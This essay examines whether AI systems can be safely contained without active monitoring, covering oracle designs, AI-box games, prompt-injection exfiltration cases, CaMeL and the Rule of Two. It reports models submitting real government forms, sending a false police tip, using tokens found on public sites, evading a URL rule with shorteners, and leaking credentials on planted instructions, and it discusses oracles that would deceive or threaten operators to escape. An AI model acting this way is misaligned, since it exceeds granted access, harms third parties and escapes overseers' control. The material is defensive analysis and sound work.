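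The NRC also considered continuous monitoring of containment integrity, but decided that the risk alone could not justify requiring it. Such a system would have counted as inspection rather than active monitoring.

### How often to inspect an AI's boundary

An operator of AI systems can copy how nuclear plants test their containments, but should not copy the long intervals between tests. A leaking containment harms the public only if an accident happens while it leaks. If serious accidents occur once in 10,000 years and the containment leaks 9 per cent of the time, an accident will coincide with a leak about once in 110,000 years.

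An agent that tries the boundary every hour does not need such a coincidence, because it will usually discover a misconfiguration before the next daily inspection. Escapes will then occur almost as often as misconfigurations, about once in 500 days. The figure of 0.1 per cent is misleading in this case because the agent can choose when to act. Daily inspection therefore protects poorly against such an agent, though it protects well against one that only occasionally does something harmful.

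The operator can deal with much of this by tying inspections to events, as the rules for air locks do. For the coding agent, the programmer could allow changes to the virtual machine only while the agent is stopped, and inspect the boundary before each start. If the inspection found a misconfiguration, the programmer could fix it before the agent had a chance to exploit it. Faults could still arise during a run. At a rate of one fault in 500 days, they would affect about one eight-hour run in 1,500.

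The inspection should include an attempt to cross the boundary. A review of the settings, like the Palisades checklist, covers only what its author thought of. Before the agent starts, a small test program inside the virtual machine could try to contact an external address and to write a file outside the shared folder. If either attempt succeeded, the agent would not start. This is a fixed rule, so the confinement remains passive. The test should run on the machine the agent will use, because a fresh copy may lack a fault that the original has.

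The inspection also has to compare the installed versions with the latest list of known flaws, because checking the settings and trying a test connection will not reveal a newly published flaw in the hypervisor.

An operator who stops watching an agent's behaviour still has to do all of this, and may have to do it more often. If an update gave the virtual machine a network connection and the coding agent began downloading files from the internet, someone watching the agent would probably notice the downloads and discover the connection. If nobody was watching, the connection would stay open until the next inspection.

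## Can a system that only answers questions be left unmonitored?

A system that only answers questions, which researchers call an oracle, should be easier to confine than the coding agent, whose boundary has to check the programs it runs and the files it edits. The idea appealed to researchers because making a highly capable AI safe in general had proved harder than expected, and an AI limited to answers might do less damage if its goals were flawed. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, defines an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They found that even this narrow approach "presents considerable challenges".

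Suppose the programmer stops using the agent and instead consults an oracle on a perfectly sealed computer, with no network, shared folder or covert channel. The programmer describes the bug, reads the suggested repair on the screen and types it into the project. The code the oracle wrote now runs outside the boundary, with whatever access the project has, even though the boundary has not failed.

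### The reader carries the answer out

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe this difficulty with a simple model in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. The oracle picks one output from a set. Most outputs end the exchange, but at least one, called e, eventually leads someone to release the oracle, which gives it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises its reward and is clever enough to find e will choose it. To get released, the oracle might deceive its readers, pretend to be benevolent, bribe or threaten them, or give answers whose consequences lead to its release much later.

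Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and eager to escape, because a design that is safe under these pessimistic assumptions should also be safe for weaker systems.

An answer can also do harm without manipulating anyone, for example if it states the wrong dose and a doctor trusts it. Fixed rules cannot generally catch such errors.

Having a careful person read every answer and reject the suspicious ones is a form of active monitoring. That person is also unusually exposed to persuasion, because the oracle can address its arguments to them directly.

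### What a container for testing needs

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, set out requirements for a container in which developers could test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks. They assumed that the developers would not know its abilities or motives beforehand. The container should do six things:

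- Block every unintended channel in or out, including radio interference and files left over from an earlier test.
- Protect logs and debugging information, so that developers see what the AI really computed.
- Run checks that stop the AI if something looks wrong, and keep the AI from removing or studying them.
- Make every run repeatable, so that developers can reproduce odd behaviour and examine it.
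- Restore the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- Keep experiments on the same hardware from communicating with each other.

An air gap helps with the first requirement but does little for the others. The third requirement involves checks that Babcock and colleagues call tripwires, and it may take the container beyond passive containment. A tripwire that stops the AI when unlisted code starts running is a fixed-rule check. But *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) also discusses tripwires that search the AI's thoughts for plans to deceive its developers, and these count as active monitoring.

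The 2017 guidelines grade containment by how much it hinders the developers. Light containment, such as a virtual machine or a firewall, hinders them little. Medium containment slows the work noticeably, and heavy containment severely limits what the AI can be used for. One heavy measure allows the AI to answer only a few yes-or-no questions and shuffles the answers before anyone sees them, so that the AI cannot arrange them into a message. Babcock and colleagues expected competitive projects to reject heavy containment. They also wrote that containment is "not a long-term solution for AI safety" and recommended it as a way to test systems while developers work on making them safe without it.

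### The AI-box role-plays

Babcock and colleagues thought that an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence should not be allowed to hold two-way conversations. Part of their evidence was a series of games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, played an AI in a box. He talked by text with another person, the gatekeeper, who could decide whether to release the AI. Yudkowsky persuaded some of the gatekeepers to let him out, although they stood to gain money by refusing. Other people later ran similar games, and some of them also won as the AI.

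These games show that some people would open the box, at least within a game, but they provide little evidence of how often a real operator would. The players kept the conversations private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the winning arguments would work on a trained operator. Some arguments may have worked only because it was a game. For example, a gatekeeper might release a pretend AI to draw public attention to the danger of real ones, but the operator of a real AI would not have that reason.

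Selection bias is another problem, because the players were volunteers and people are more likely to talk about a surprising win than a dull loss. Five reported wins could mean a success rate of 100 per cent if there were five games, or 10 per cent if there were fifty. Babcock and colleagues called the games informal studies and noted that nobody had yet explored countermeasures or the ways an AI might get people to open a container by accident.

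### Experiments on AI persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on persuasion, from four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes.

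The human persuaders had strong incentives. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group shifted agreement compared with the control group, and how much further the AI shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
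|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The comparison for the coached debaters uses only the AI conversations from the same experiment. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them, but the coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

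In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

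A limit on length and speed, which needs no monitor, removed about 30 per cent of the AI's effect, but the slowed-down AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world. Withholding information about the operator, which Babcock and colleagues recommend, may achieve less. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which factual detail mattered more than tailoring the message to the person, though another study it cites found tailored messages significantly more persuasive.

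The experiments did not test whether an AI can persuade an operator to release it. The participants had no duty to resist and lost at most £1 by giving in, whereas an operator has instructions, training and colleagues to consult. A 13-point shift in average opinion also does not measure how many people would break a rule. The effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who rated the policies again five to ten months later.

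However, a real operator is more vulnerable in some ways. Operators may talk to the same system every day for months, and a single lapse may be enough for the system to get out. A company can reduce this risk by giving the operator no means of releasing the system, but the operator can still take its answers out and act on them.

### A sealed room for the operator

A designer could try to give the AI no reason to manipulate people, rather than making manipulation harder. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes such a design, called boxed myopic AI. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a system chooses actions to maximize a numerical reward. A very capable reinforcement learning system might gain power over people in order to control its own reward.

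In this design, the operator is inside the box with the computer:

1. The operator enters a room that lets no information out while its door is closed, and starts an episode.
2. The AI prints some text. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
3. They repeat this for a fixed number of steps.
4. If the operator presses the button to open the door early, every remaining step receives a reward of 0 before the door opens.

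The AI maximizes only the total reward for the current episode. Suppose an episode has ten steps with an expected reward of 0.8 each, or 8 in all. If the AI persuades the operator to leave after six steps, it gets 4.8. Anything the operator then does for it in the outside world comes too late to add to that total.

The operator does not need to watch for dangerous behaviour. Cohen and colleagues include an operator because no program can score tasks such as writing a good argument, and they state that the operator's presence is not a safety measure. The protection comes from the rule that connects the door to the reward, so the confinement is passive.

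Confinement without active monitoring works only if the AI learns a correct model of its situation from experience. It might instead conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and that an operator who has left the room could arrange for someone to change that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, past experience cannot rule out this possibility.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the AI favour models that need little memory during an episode. A model that needs ℓ memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.01, three extra cells make a model's starting weight a million times smaller. A model that tracks how the outside world changes during an episode should need extra cells, so the AI should come to reject it.

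They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that the AI's actions in that episode have caused. The safety theorem is

P(from some episode onwards, the AI always uses a benign model) → 1 as β → 0

It requires several assumptions:

- The possibilities that the AI considers at the start include the true description of its world.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one.
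- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The assumption about memory is plausible but unproven. Cohen and colleagues support it by showing that, among programs that did well at a set of standard tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. The theorem also gives no date by which the AI becomes safe, and they offer only informal arguments about the period before then. Nobody can build the design as described, because the AI would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) presents the result again and still calls the design impractical.

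Even a working version would aim to convince the operator, so its answers would be correct only as far as the operator could recognise errors. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because people who discover a faulty answer can learn from it, ask the AI to argue against its next proposal, and gradually become better judges. This is reasonable for a proposal that people can easily test, but less reassuring for a bridge whose flaw appears after ten years of traffic.

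### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle removes the motive in a different way. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic scorer waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On all other occasions, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. The reward is

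R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score that is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F.

For example, a shop asks an oracle how many bicycles it will sell next month. Sales are equally likely to be 80 or 120, so the best estimate is 100. The score is 1,000 − (F − o)², where F is the forecast and o is the actual number sold, and the system hides one answer in 100. Suppose the answer 137 would, for some reason, lead the shopkeeper to release the oracle.

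| Answer | Score if sales are 80 | Score if sales are 120 | Average score when hidden | Expected reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 6 |
| 110 | 100 | 900 | 500 | 5 |
| 137 | −2,249 | 711 | −769 | −7.69 |

The shopkeeper sees 99 out of every 100 answers, but the oracle gets no reward for those. It is rewarded only for the hidden answers, which cannot influence anyone, so 137 would just be a bad forecast. The oracle therefore forecasts 100 every time.

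This works only if the oracle cannot fool the automatic scorer, influence the random draw, or know the draw's result in advance. If it knew that someone would read its answer, it would have no reason to give a good one.

The design also restricts which questions people can ask. A scorer can count bicycles, but it can score the answer to "will this treatment work?" only if someone tests the treatment after a hidden answer. People must not respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. Learning is also slow, since an oracle that needs 500 scored answers would have to answer about 50,000 questions at this rate. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that avoids hiding real answers, because answers are hidden only in the world that the oracle uses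 for planning.

The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so it can be wrong when reading the answer changes the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Its error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones, which affected the companies' profits.

Boxed myopic AI and the counterfactual oracle both rely on the AI pursuing the reward its designers specified. If training has given it some other aim, neither design would stop it from using its answers to pursue that aim.

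### Limiting the answers and the data

A designer who does not trust the AI's motives can restrict its answers to a short list. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a low-bandwidth oracle. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", neither is likely to get the oracle released.

However, such answers can add up to a longer message. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form more than a million sequences. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the oracle pursue only the reward for its next answer. They also warn against splitting a question between two oracles. Suppose people consider five bits, or one answer out of 32, the safe limit, but a question has 1,024 possible answers. Two oracles could give five bits each. If nobody can check the first half before seeing the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message and share the benefit. If people can check and reward each half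 separately, the method is safe under the model's assumptions.

Some people argue that boxing becomes manageable if developers limit the training data as well as the answers. In a proposal called STEM AI, developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. With no information about people, the system should have difficulty manipulating them. Developers could also withhold clocks, network access and sources of randomness to keep the system from learning about its surroundings through side channels. Supporters expect these restrictions to reduce computing performance only slightly.

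The idea has a sound basis because developers control everything a contained AI learns from, whereas ordinary security engineers cannot control what attackers read, as Babcock and colleagues point out. But Babcock and colleagues also say that nobody knows how much a very capable system could infer from a little data. Even a set of physics problems contains clues about the people who chose them, such as what they find difficult and what they can build.

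The larger drawback is that restricting the data makes the system less useful. Pure mathematics requires almost no information about the world, but cancer research requires a lot of chemistry and biology, and designing a better computer chip requires details of existing factories and engineering tools. Advice on an election or a negotiation requires knowledge of people, which the proposal withholds. A language model trained on ordinary text already has much of that knowledge, and removing all of it would be very hard. Competing developers would also be tempted to add data whenever it made their systems more useful. Restricting the data therefore makes most sense for problems that more data would not help solve.

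### Answers that a machine can check

An oracle comes closest to needing no monitor when a simple program can check its answers. For example, someone asks for the prime factors of 8,051, with the smaller one first. The program checks that both numbers are prime, multiplies them, and passes on only the correct answer, "83, 97". Even if the oracle is hostile and far more intelligent than its users, it can only choose whether they receive that answer or none.

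Checking the oracle's factors before releasing them nearly satisfies Lampson's masking rule, which requires that the customer determine everything that leaves through the legitimate channel. The person asking does not know the factors but has already determined them by choosing the number. If the checker also releases its result at a fixed time, so that a delay cannot carry a message, the oracle controls only one bit.

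Questions with many correct answers let the oracle hide more information. If 1,023 different school timetables meet all the requirements, the oracle has 1,024 options, including silence, and can hide ten bits in its choice. Asking for the best timetable by some exact measure would reduce the number of options, provided the checker could confirm that no better one exists.

A mathematical theorem usually has many possible proofs, so the oracle could hide a message in the one it writes. The checker can prevent this by withholding the proof and reporting only that the statement is proved. People then learn just that one fact, and they can rely on it without trusting the oracle, though they must still trust the checker, the hardware and the formal statement of the theorem. But mathematicians often want to understand why a theorem is true, and for that they would have to read text that the oracle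 wrote.

Few practical questions have answers that a machine can check completely. A laboratory test can confirm that a molecule binds to a target in the body, but not that it is safe as a drug. A programmer could ask the system for a repaired program and a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. If the specification requires only that the program return a sorted list, a program that returns the list and also deletes the user's files would pass the check.

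## Why does the argument weaken when the system can act?

An oracle's answer has no effect until somebody uses it, so there is time to check it first. An agent acts directly, so only the boundary can stop a request before it takes effect. The coding agent could do little outside its shared folder while its virtual machine had no network. Suppose the programmer now lets it contact one outside service, the website where the company stores its code, so that it can fetch the latest source code and submit its repairs by itself. The allowlist then has one entry, and the filter drops all other traffic.

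### What one permission contains

The programmer has two functions of the website in mind, downloading and uploading, but the same address also leads to others.

| Function of the website | Legitimate use | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Download code | Start from the latest version | Brings in text that strangers wrote |
| Upload a new version | Hand in the repair | Carries out any file the agent can read |
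| Create a project | None for this job | Publishes the company's code if the project is public |
| Comment on a bug report | Ask a customer for details | Sends a message to everyone who follows the report |
| Run automatic tests | Check the repair | Runs the agent's code on a computer outside the boundary |
| Delete an old version | Tidy up | Destroys a colleague's work |

The programmer cannot confine the website, so under Lampson's rule of transitivity the website and every function it offers become part of the trusted base. A proof about the boundary helps little here because it covers the request the agent sends but not what the website does in response. This is a gap in what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. The website can also add functions later. Anthropic points out that a user can fix the version of a locally installed tool, but a remote service can change at any time after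 the user has approved it.

A more detailed filter could decode the traffic and permit only downloads from one project and uploads to it. This would rule out most of the entries in the table. But the filter could still judge only the request, and the same kind of request can serve different purposes. An upload might contain a repaired function, or the same function with a customer's password hidden in a comment. A rule can search uploads for known passwords, but an agent trying to leak one could disguise it.

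### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about this kind of failure, set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler that the company kept in a system directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics in that directory, so it had permission to write to any file there (Agent Communications Vault, *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)*). Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills with the debugging output.

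The access control worked as designed. The customer had named the file, but the operating system checked whether the compiler had the authority to write to it, and it did. More generally, GNU's *confused deputy* explains that the problem can arise when naming a thing is separate from being authorised to use it. A deputy is a program that uses its own authority on someone else's behalf.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies an object and gives its holder the right to use it. In the modern version shown in UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, a separate program with little authority opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler. The compiler no longer needs broad rights over the system directory, so a user can't overwrite the billing file by naming it as the debugging file.

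An AI agent is easier to confuse than a compiler. The customer could direct Hardy's compiler only at a few fixed points, such as the file name. An agent receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text, so any sentence in any file might direct it. The security company Semgrep, in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), expects agents to increase the number of confused deputies and recommends capabilities as the answer. Capabilities would help by limiting what an agent can misuse, but an agent usually needs several at once and can combine them. For example, an agent with both the right to read private files and the right to upload can leak those files, even though each right is fairly harmless alone.

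### Data that left through a permitted destination

This happened in Claude Cowork, whose allowlist included Anthropic's own service because the product cannot work without it. An outside party showed Anthropic that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The filter let them through because the destination was on the allowlist, so the data was stolen even though, by Anthropic's account, the sandbox had worked perfectly.

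Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better seen as a grant of capability than as a filter on destinations. By permitting its own address, it had permitted uploads to any Anthropic account. The new filter passes only requests that carry the token issued to the agent's virtual machine, so the agent can no longer use someone else's key. The fix ties the destination to the user's authority, much as a capability would. But it repairs only one function of one service, and Anthropic could make it only because it knew how its own service identifies accounts. An operator who permits 50 outside services would need to find a similar fix for each.

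An agent's own judgement may add little protection, as an internal exercise at Anthropic showed in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt the researcher had written. The prompt read like routine task instructions, but one step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

That figure comes from a single prompt written by a professional, so it is not a general success rate for planted instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted nearly all single attempts on the benchmark mentioned earlier, but here the instructions came from the user, whom the agent is supposed to obey. A classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had none to detect, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed the same script. Anthropic says only limits on the environment would have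 worked, namely a block on the outgoing traffic and a file boundary that kept the agent from the credentials.

This is good evidence for relying on fixed boundaries rather than judgement, but keeping the credentials out of the virtual machine is more dependable than blocking traffic. The traffic block would have worked because the attacker's address was not on the allowlist. If the same prompt had told the coding agent to upload the credentials to a project on the code-hosting website, the allowlist would have permitted the upload. Keeping the credentials out of the virtual machine would have worked in both cases.

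### Actions on live websites

Agents can also misuse a permission when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described cases in which Claude models submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around limits on data and on their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies.

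Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an unreleased research model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. The article also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final step of another form, but it expected one more confirmation page and submitted the form several times. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026) reports that a model submitted 20 applications for US visas during testing.

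Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) reports that the tip included the sentence "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," although the police page had not described a suspect. Anthropic believes the model was inventing sample content and did not mean to deceive anyone. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but whoever wrote them had not thought to rule out submitting forms.

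A boundary that permits general web access has the same gap. Sending a form is an ordinary web request, and a fixed rule can't distinguish a sample tip from a real one. The rule could have prevented the mistake only by blocking the police website or all forms.

Other models obtained access that nobody at Anthropic had given them. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in a settings file that a local government's online map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to query the map's server directly. While working for an Anthropic researcher, it also found that a state agency's public dashboard issues a token to any visitor, and used one to get data that the agency charges for. The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State's Voter Data* probably describes this second case, which it places in Georgia. Anthropic says the data were total vote counts for a statistics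 project and that Claude took no individual voter records, although the headline refers to "voter data."

Several models also bypassed a fixed rule at Anthropic, which limits the length of the web addresses that some of its tools will fetch, partly to block injection attacks. The models used free services that shorten addresses. The rule checked only the short address the model supplied, not the long one it redirected to. Schneider had assumed that an enforcement mechanism receives every relevant step, but this rule did not receive the redirect.

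Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and ranks them well below the break-ins it disclosed in July and September. The police account supports this for the homicide tip, which the department's system marked as spam. The cases come from one company's search of its own records, so they do not show how common such behaviour is, and many began with a task that was unclear or impossible. Still, this kind of failure can go unnoticed, as it did when the model sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

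### Output that other software runs

A permitted action can also have effects later, when a program outside the boundary uses what the agent produced. In one of the July cases, Claude wrote a malicious Python package during a security test. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a security company's system automatically installed the package to scan it for malware. The code then ran with that system's access, took credentials and reached other machines. Axios found no sign that the model had goals of its own. Claude seemed to be trying to complete its test, like the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems the same month.

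The scanner was a confused deputy because it used its authority inside the security company's network on behalf of a stranger's code. The coding agent's upload could have the same result, since many code-hosting services test each new version automatically. If the test server holds the password for publishing the company's software, the agent's code can use that password even if the agent never had access to it.

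The programmer can extend the boundary to the test server by removing its network connection and passwords. This is Lampson's rule of transitivity again, applied to programs that run after the agent has finished. The programmer cannot keep extending the boundary indefinitely, because the company eventually ships the code to customers, whose computers it does not control.

### Narrower permissions

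Operators have several ways to make a permission less dangerous without having anyone watch the agent.

Read-only access is the simplest restriction. Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without deletion. Even a hostile agent can't damage a read-only folder, but it can still leak secrets, because it only has to read the files to do so, as in both the Cowork case and the internal exercise. Web access is also hard to make read-only, because even a page request can send data in the address, and some pages let any visitor write. Infosecurity Magazine reports that agents on a web research task left about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki, which they used to share answers and ways around their sandbox. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

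An operator can also issue narrow, short-lived credentials. Cowork's virtual machine receives a token that lasts one session and carries fewer rights than the user has, and Anthropic can cancel it without affecting the user's own login. The coding agent's token might last eight hours and allow only downloads from one private project and uploads to it. It could not create projects, post comments or delete old versions. Expiry protects against someone who steals the token and tries it the next day, but not against misuse during the run, because an upload takes seconds. Narrow credentials also fail if the agent can pick up others, such as the attacker's key in Cowork or the tokens that public websites give every visitor. The boundary therefore has to reject any credential that the operator did not issue.

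Caps on spending and on the number of actions limit the total harm. If an agent can take at most N actions and each can do harm of at most h, then

total harm ≤ N × h

An agent limited to four payments a day of up to £50 each can lose £200 a day, or £6,000 in 30 days. The formula is useful for payments because the operator sets h, but for most other actions nobody knows h. A limit of one form a day would have spread the 20 visa applications over 20 days, giving someone a chance to notice, but it would still have allowed the homicide tip. The cap must also cover all of an operator's agents together, or 100 agents could lose £20,000 a day.

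A code-hosting service usually keeps old versions, so the programmer can undo a bad upload if the agent cannot delete them. But somebody has to notice the damage while the old version still exists. If the service kept old versions for 30 days, a mistake that took 72 days to discover, as the homicide tip did, would be permanent. No one can undo a leak, because the recipient already knows the secret.

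Staging delays the effect of an agent's changes by holding them in a separate area until they meet some condition. If the condition is a fixed test, such as passing the project's 500 automatic checks, confinement stays passive, but harmful code that passes the checks still takes effect. If a person has to approve each change, the operator has returned to active monitoring.

Even with all these restrictions, the coding agent could still submit bad code and leak secrets to anyone who can read the private project. That is much less than the original permission allowed, and it may be acceptable for a small project with trusted members.

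### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, restricts what an agent can do with data as well as which services it can reach. It is designed to stop prompt injection without having to recognise it. As *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later work that builds on it, explains, CaMeL divides the agent into two language models and an ordinary program called the interpreter:

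1. The planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python, before the system reads any untrusted data.
2. The interpreter runs the plan and is the only part that can use tools.
3. When the plan needs a fact from an untrusted document, a second model extracts it. The interpreter stores the result as a value and never passes it back to the planning model as an instruction.
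4. Each value carries a label that records where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities.
5. Before each use of a tool, a policy examines the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or denies the action.

Suppose the programmer asks the system to email a private report to the reviewer named in the project notes. The plan has four steps: read the notes, extract the reviewer's address, open the report, and send it to that address. An attacker has added an instruction to the notes to send the company's passwords as well. The instruction has no effect, because the plan is already complete and contains no such step.

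A cleverer attacker might replace the reviewer's address with their own. The plan would then run as written and send the report to the attacker, so separating the two models is not enough. But the report's label lists the company's staff as its permitted readers. The attacker's address is not on that list, so the policy blocks the email. Because the policy applies fixed rules, this protection is passive even though language models carry out the task.

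Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with planted attacks. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 per cent for an agent with no defence. The guarantees come from CaMeL's design, so they do not depend on how many attacks the benchmark contained. But they are only as good as the policies, which somebody has to write for every tool.

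*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that a sandbox that permits email cannot stop an injected prompt from sending sensitive data in a plausible message, but CaMeL can check each message against the labels on its contents. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because some of the language's features make a plan hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

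The design helps less when the harmful step comes from the user's request or from the planning model itself. In Anthropic's internal exercise, the planted step was in the user's prompt, so the planning model would have treated it as legitimate. A policy that forbade sending credentials anywhere might still have stopped it. Most of the live-website cases involved no planted text, and a planning model could include "submit the form" in its plan by mistake.

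Fixed plans also suit some jobs better than others. An assistant can plan an email before reading the notes, but a programmer looking for a bug decides what to open next from what the last file contained. The coding agent would have to work the same way, so few of its steps could be fixed in advance.

### At most two of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule, which developers can apply when they design an agent. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

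- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

The reasoning is that an attacker who wants to steal a user's emails has to get instructions to the agent, and the agent has to be able to read the emails and send them out. Removing any one of these three conditions stops the attack. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair.

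| Properties kept | Meta's example | How Meta restricts the third |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input, sensitive access | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the customer's details | A person confirms every action, and the agent cannot visit addresses it has made up |
| Untrusted input, power to act | A research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms | The browser runs in a sandbox without saved logins, and the agent has little private information |
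| Sensitive access, power to act | A coding agent that works on a company's internal systems | A filter admits only data from approved authors |

An agent can move from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then permanently lose all outside communication when it gains access to internal systems. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file works the same way. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta requires supervision, either by a person who approves actions or by "another reliable means of validation".

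Only some of these arrangements are passive. A browser without saved logins needs no monitoring, but the travel assistant relies on a person to confirm each booking. The security vendor Evoke Security (2025) objects that this shifts the job of checking to the user, who often fails at it. Meta concedes that a user might confirm a warning without reading it.

A diagram of the rule in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every pair "Safe", which is too strong. The homicide tip needed no access to private data. The model read a public web page and sent a form, which harmed the police department. Meta's own research assistant, which fills in forms on websites it does not control, could do the same. An agent with sensitive access and the power to act can delete a company's database by mistake without reading any untrusted text. An agent that only reads untrusted text and private data can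 still give its user a false answer. Meta acknowledges most of this. It presents the rule as protection against the worst results of prompt injection and says the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

The coding agent with its new permission reads private source code and can upload files, so the rule bars it from taking untrusted input. That excludes bug reports from customers and most of the free software libraries that modern programs depend on. The programmer could split the work between one session that reads a bug report and has no other access, and another that repairs the code. Anthropic warns that this can backfire if the second session trusts the first one's output more than the original report, because an attacker's instructions may survive in the summary. A fixed format reduces that risk. For example, if the first session can pass on only an error number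 between 1 and 999, the instructions can't get through.

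## Why does the argument weaken when the system can change its own inputs?

Two sessions that share only an error number are safe from each other's text, but the second gets almost no information from the first. Suppose the programmer instead lets the coding agent keep a notes file in the shared folder. At the end of each session, the agent writes down what it found, such as which tests are slow, and it reads these notes at the start of the next session.

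Without the notes, the agent's inputs are the same whatever it did the day before. Engineers call this an open loop. With the notes, yesterday's output is part of today's input, and the loop is closed. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, write the cycle as two equations. Let M_t be the memory after session t, x_t the user's request, and τ_t the record of everything that happened in the session:

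c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

Before the session, a retrieval procedure ρ picks the stored items c_t that seem relevant, and the agent reads them along with the request. After the session, an update procedure U adds to or rewrites the memory. Since τ_t depends on c_t, one bad entry can affect every later state of the memory. Lampson avoided this by requiring a confined program to be memoryless.

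### What a test before deployment measures

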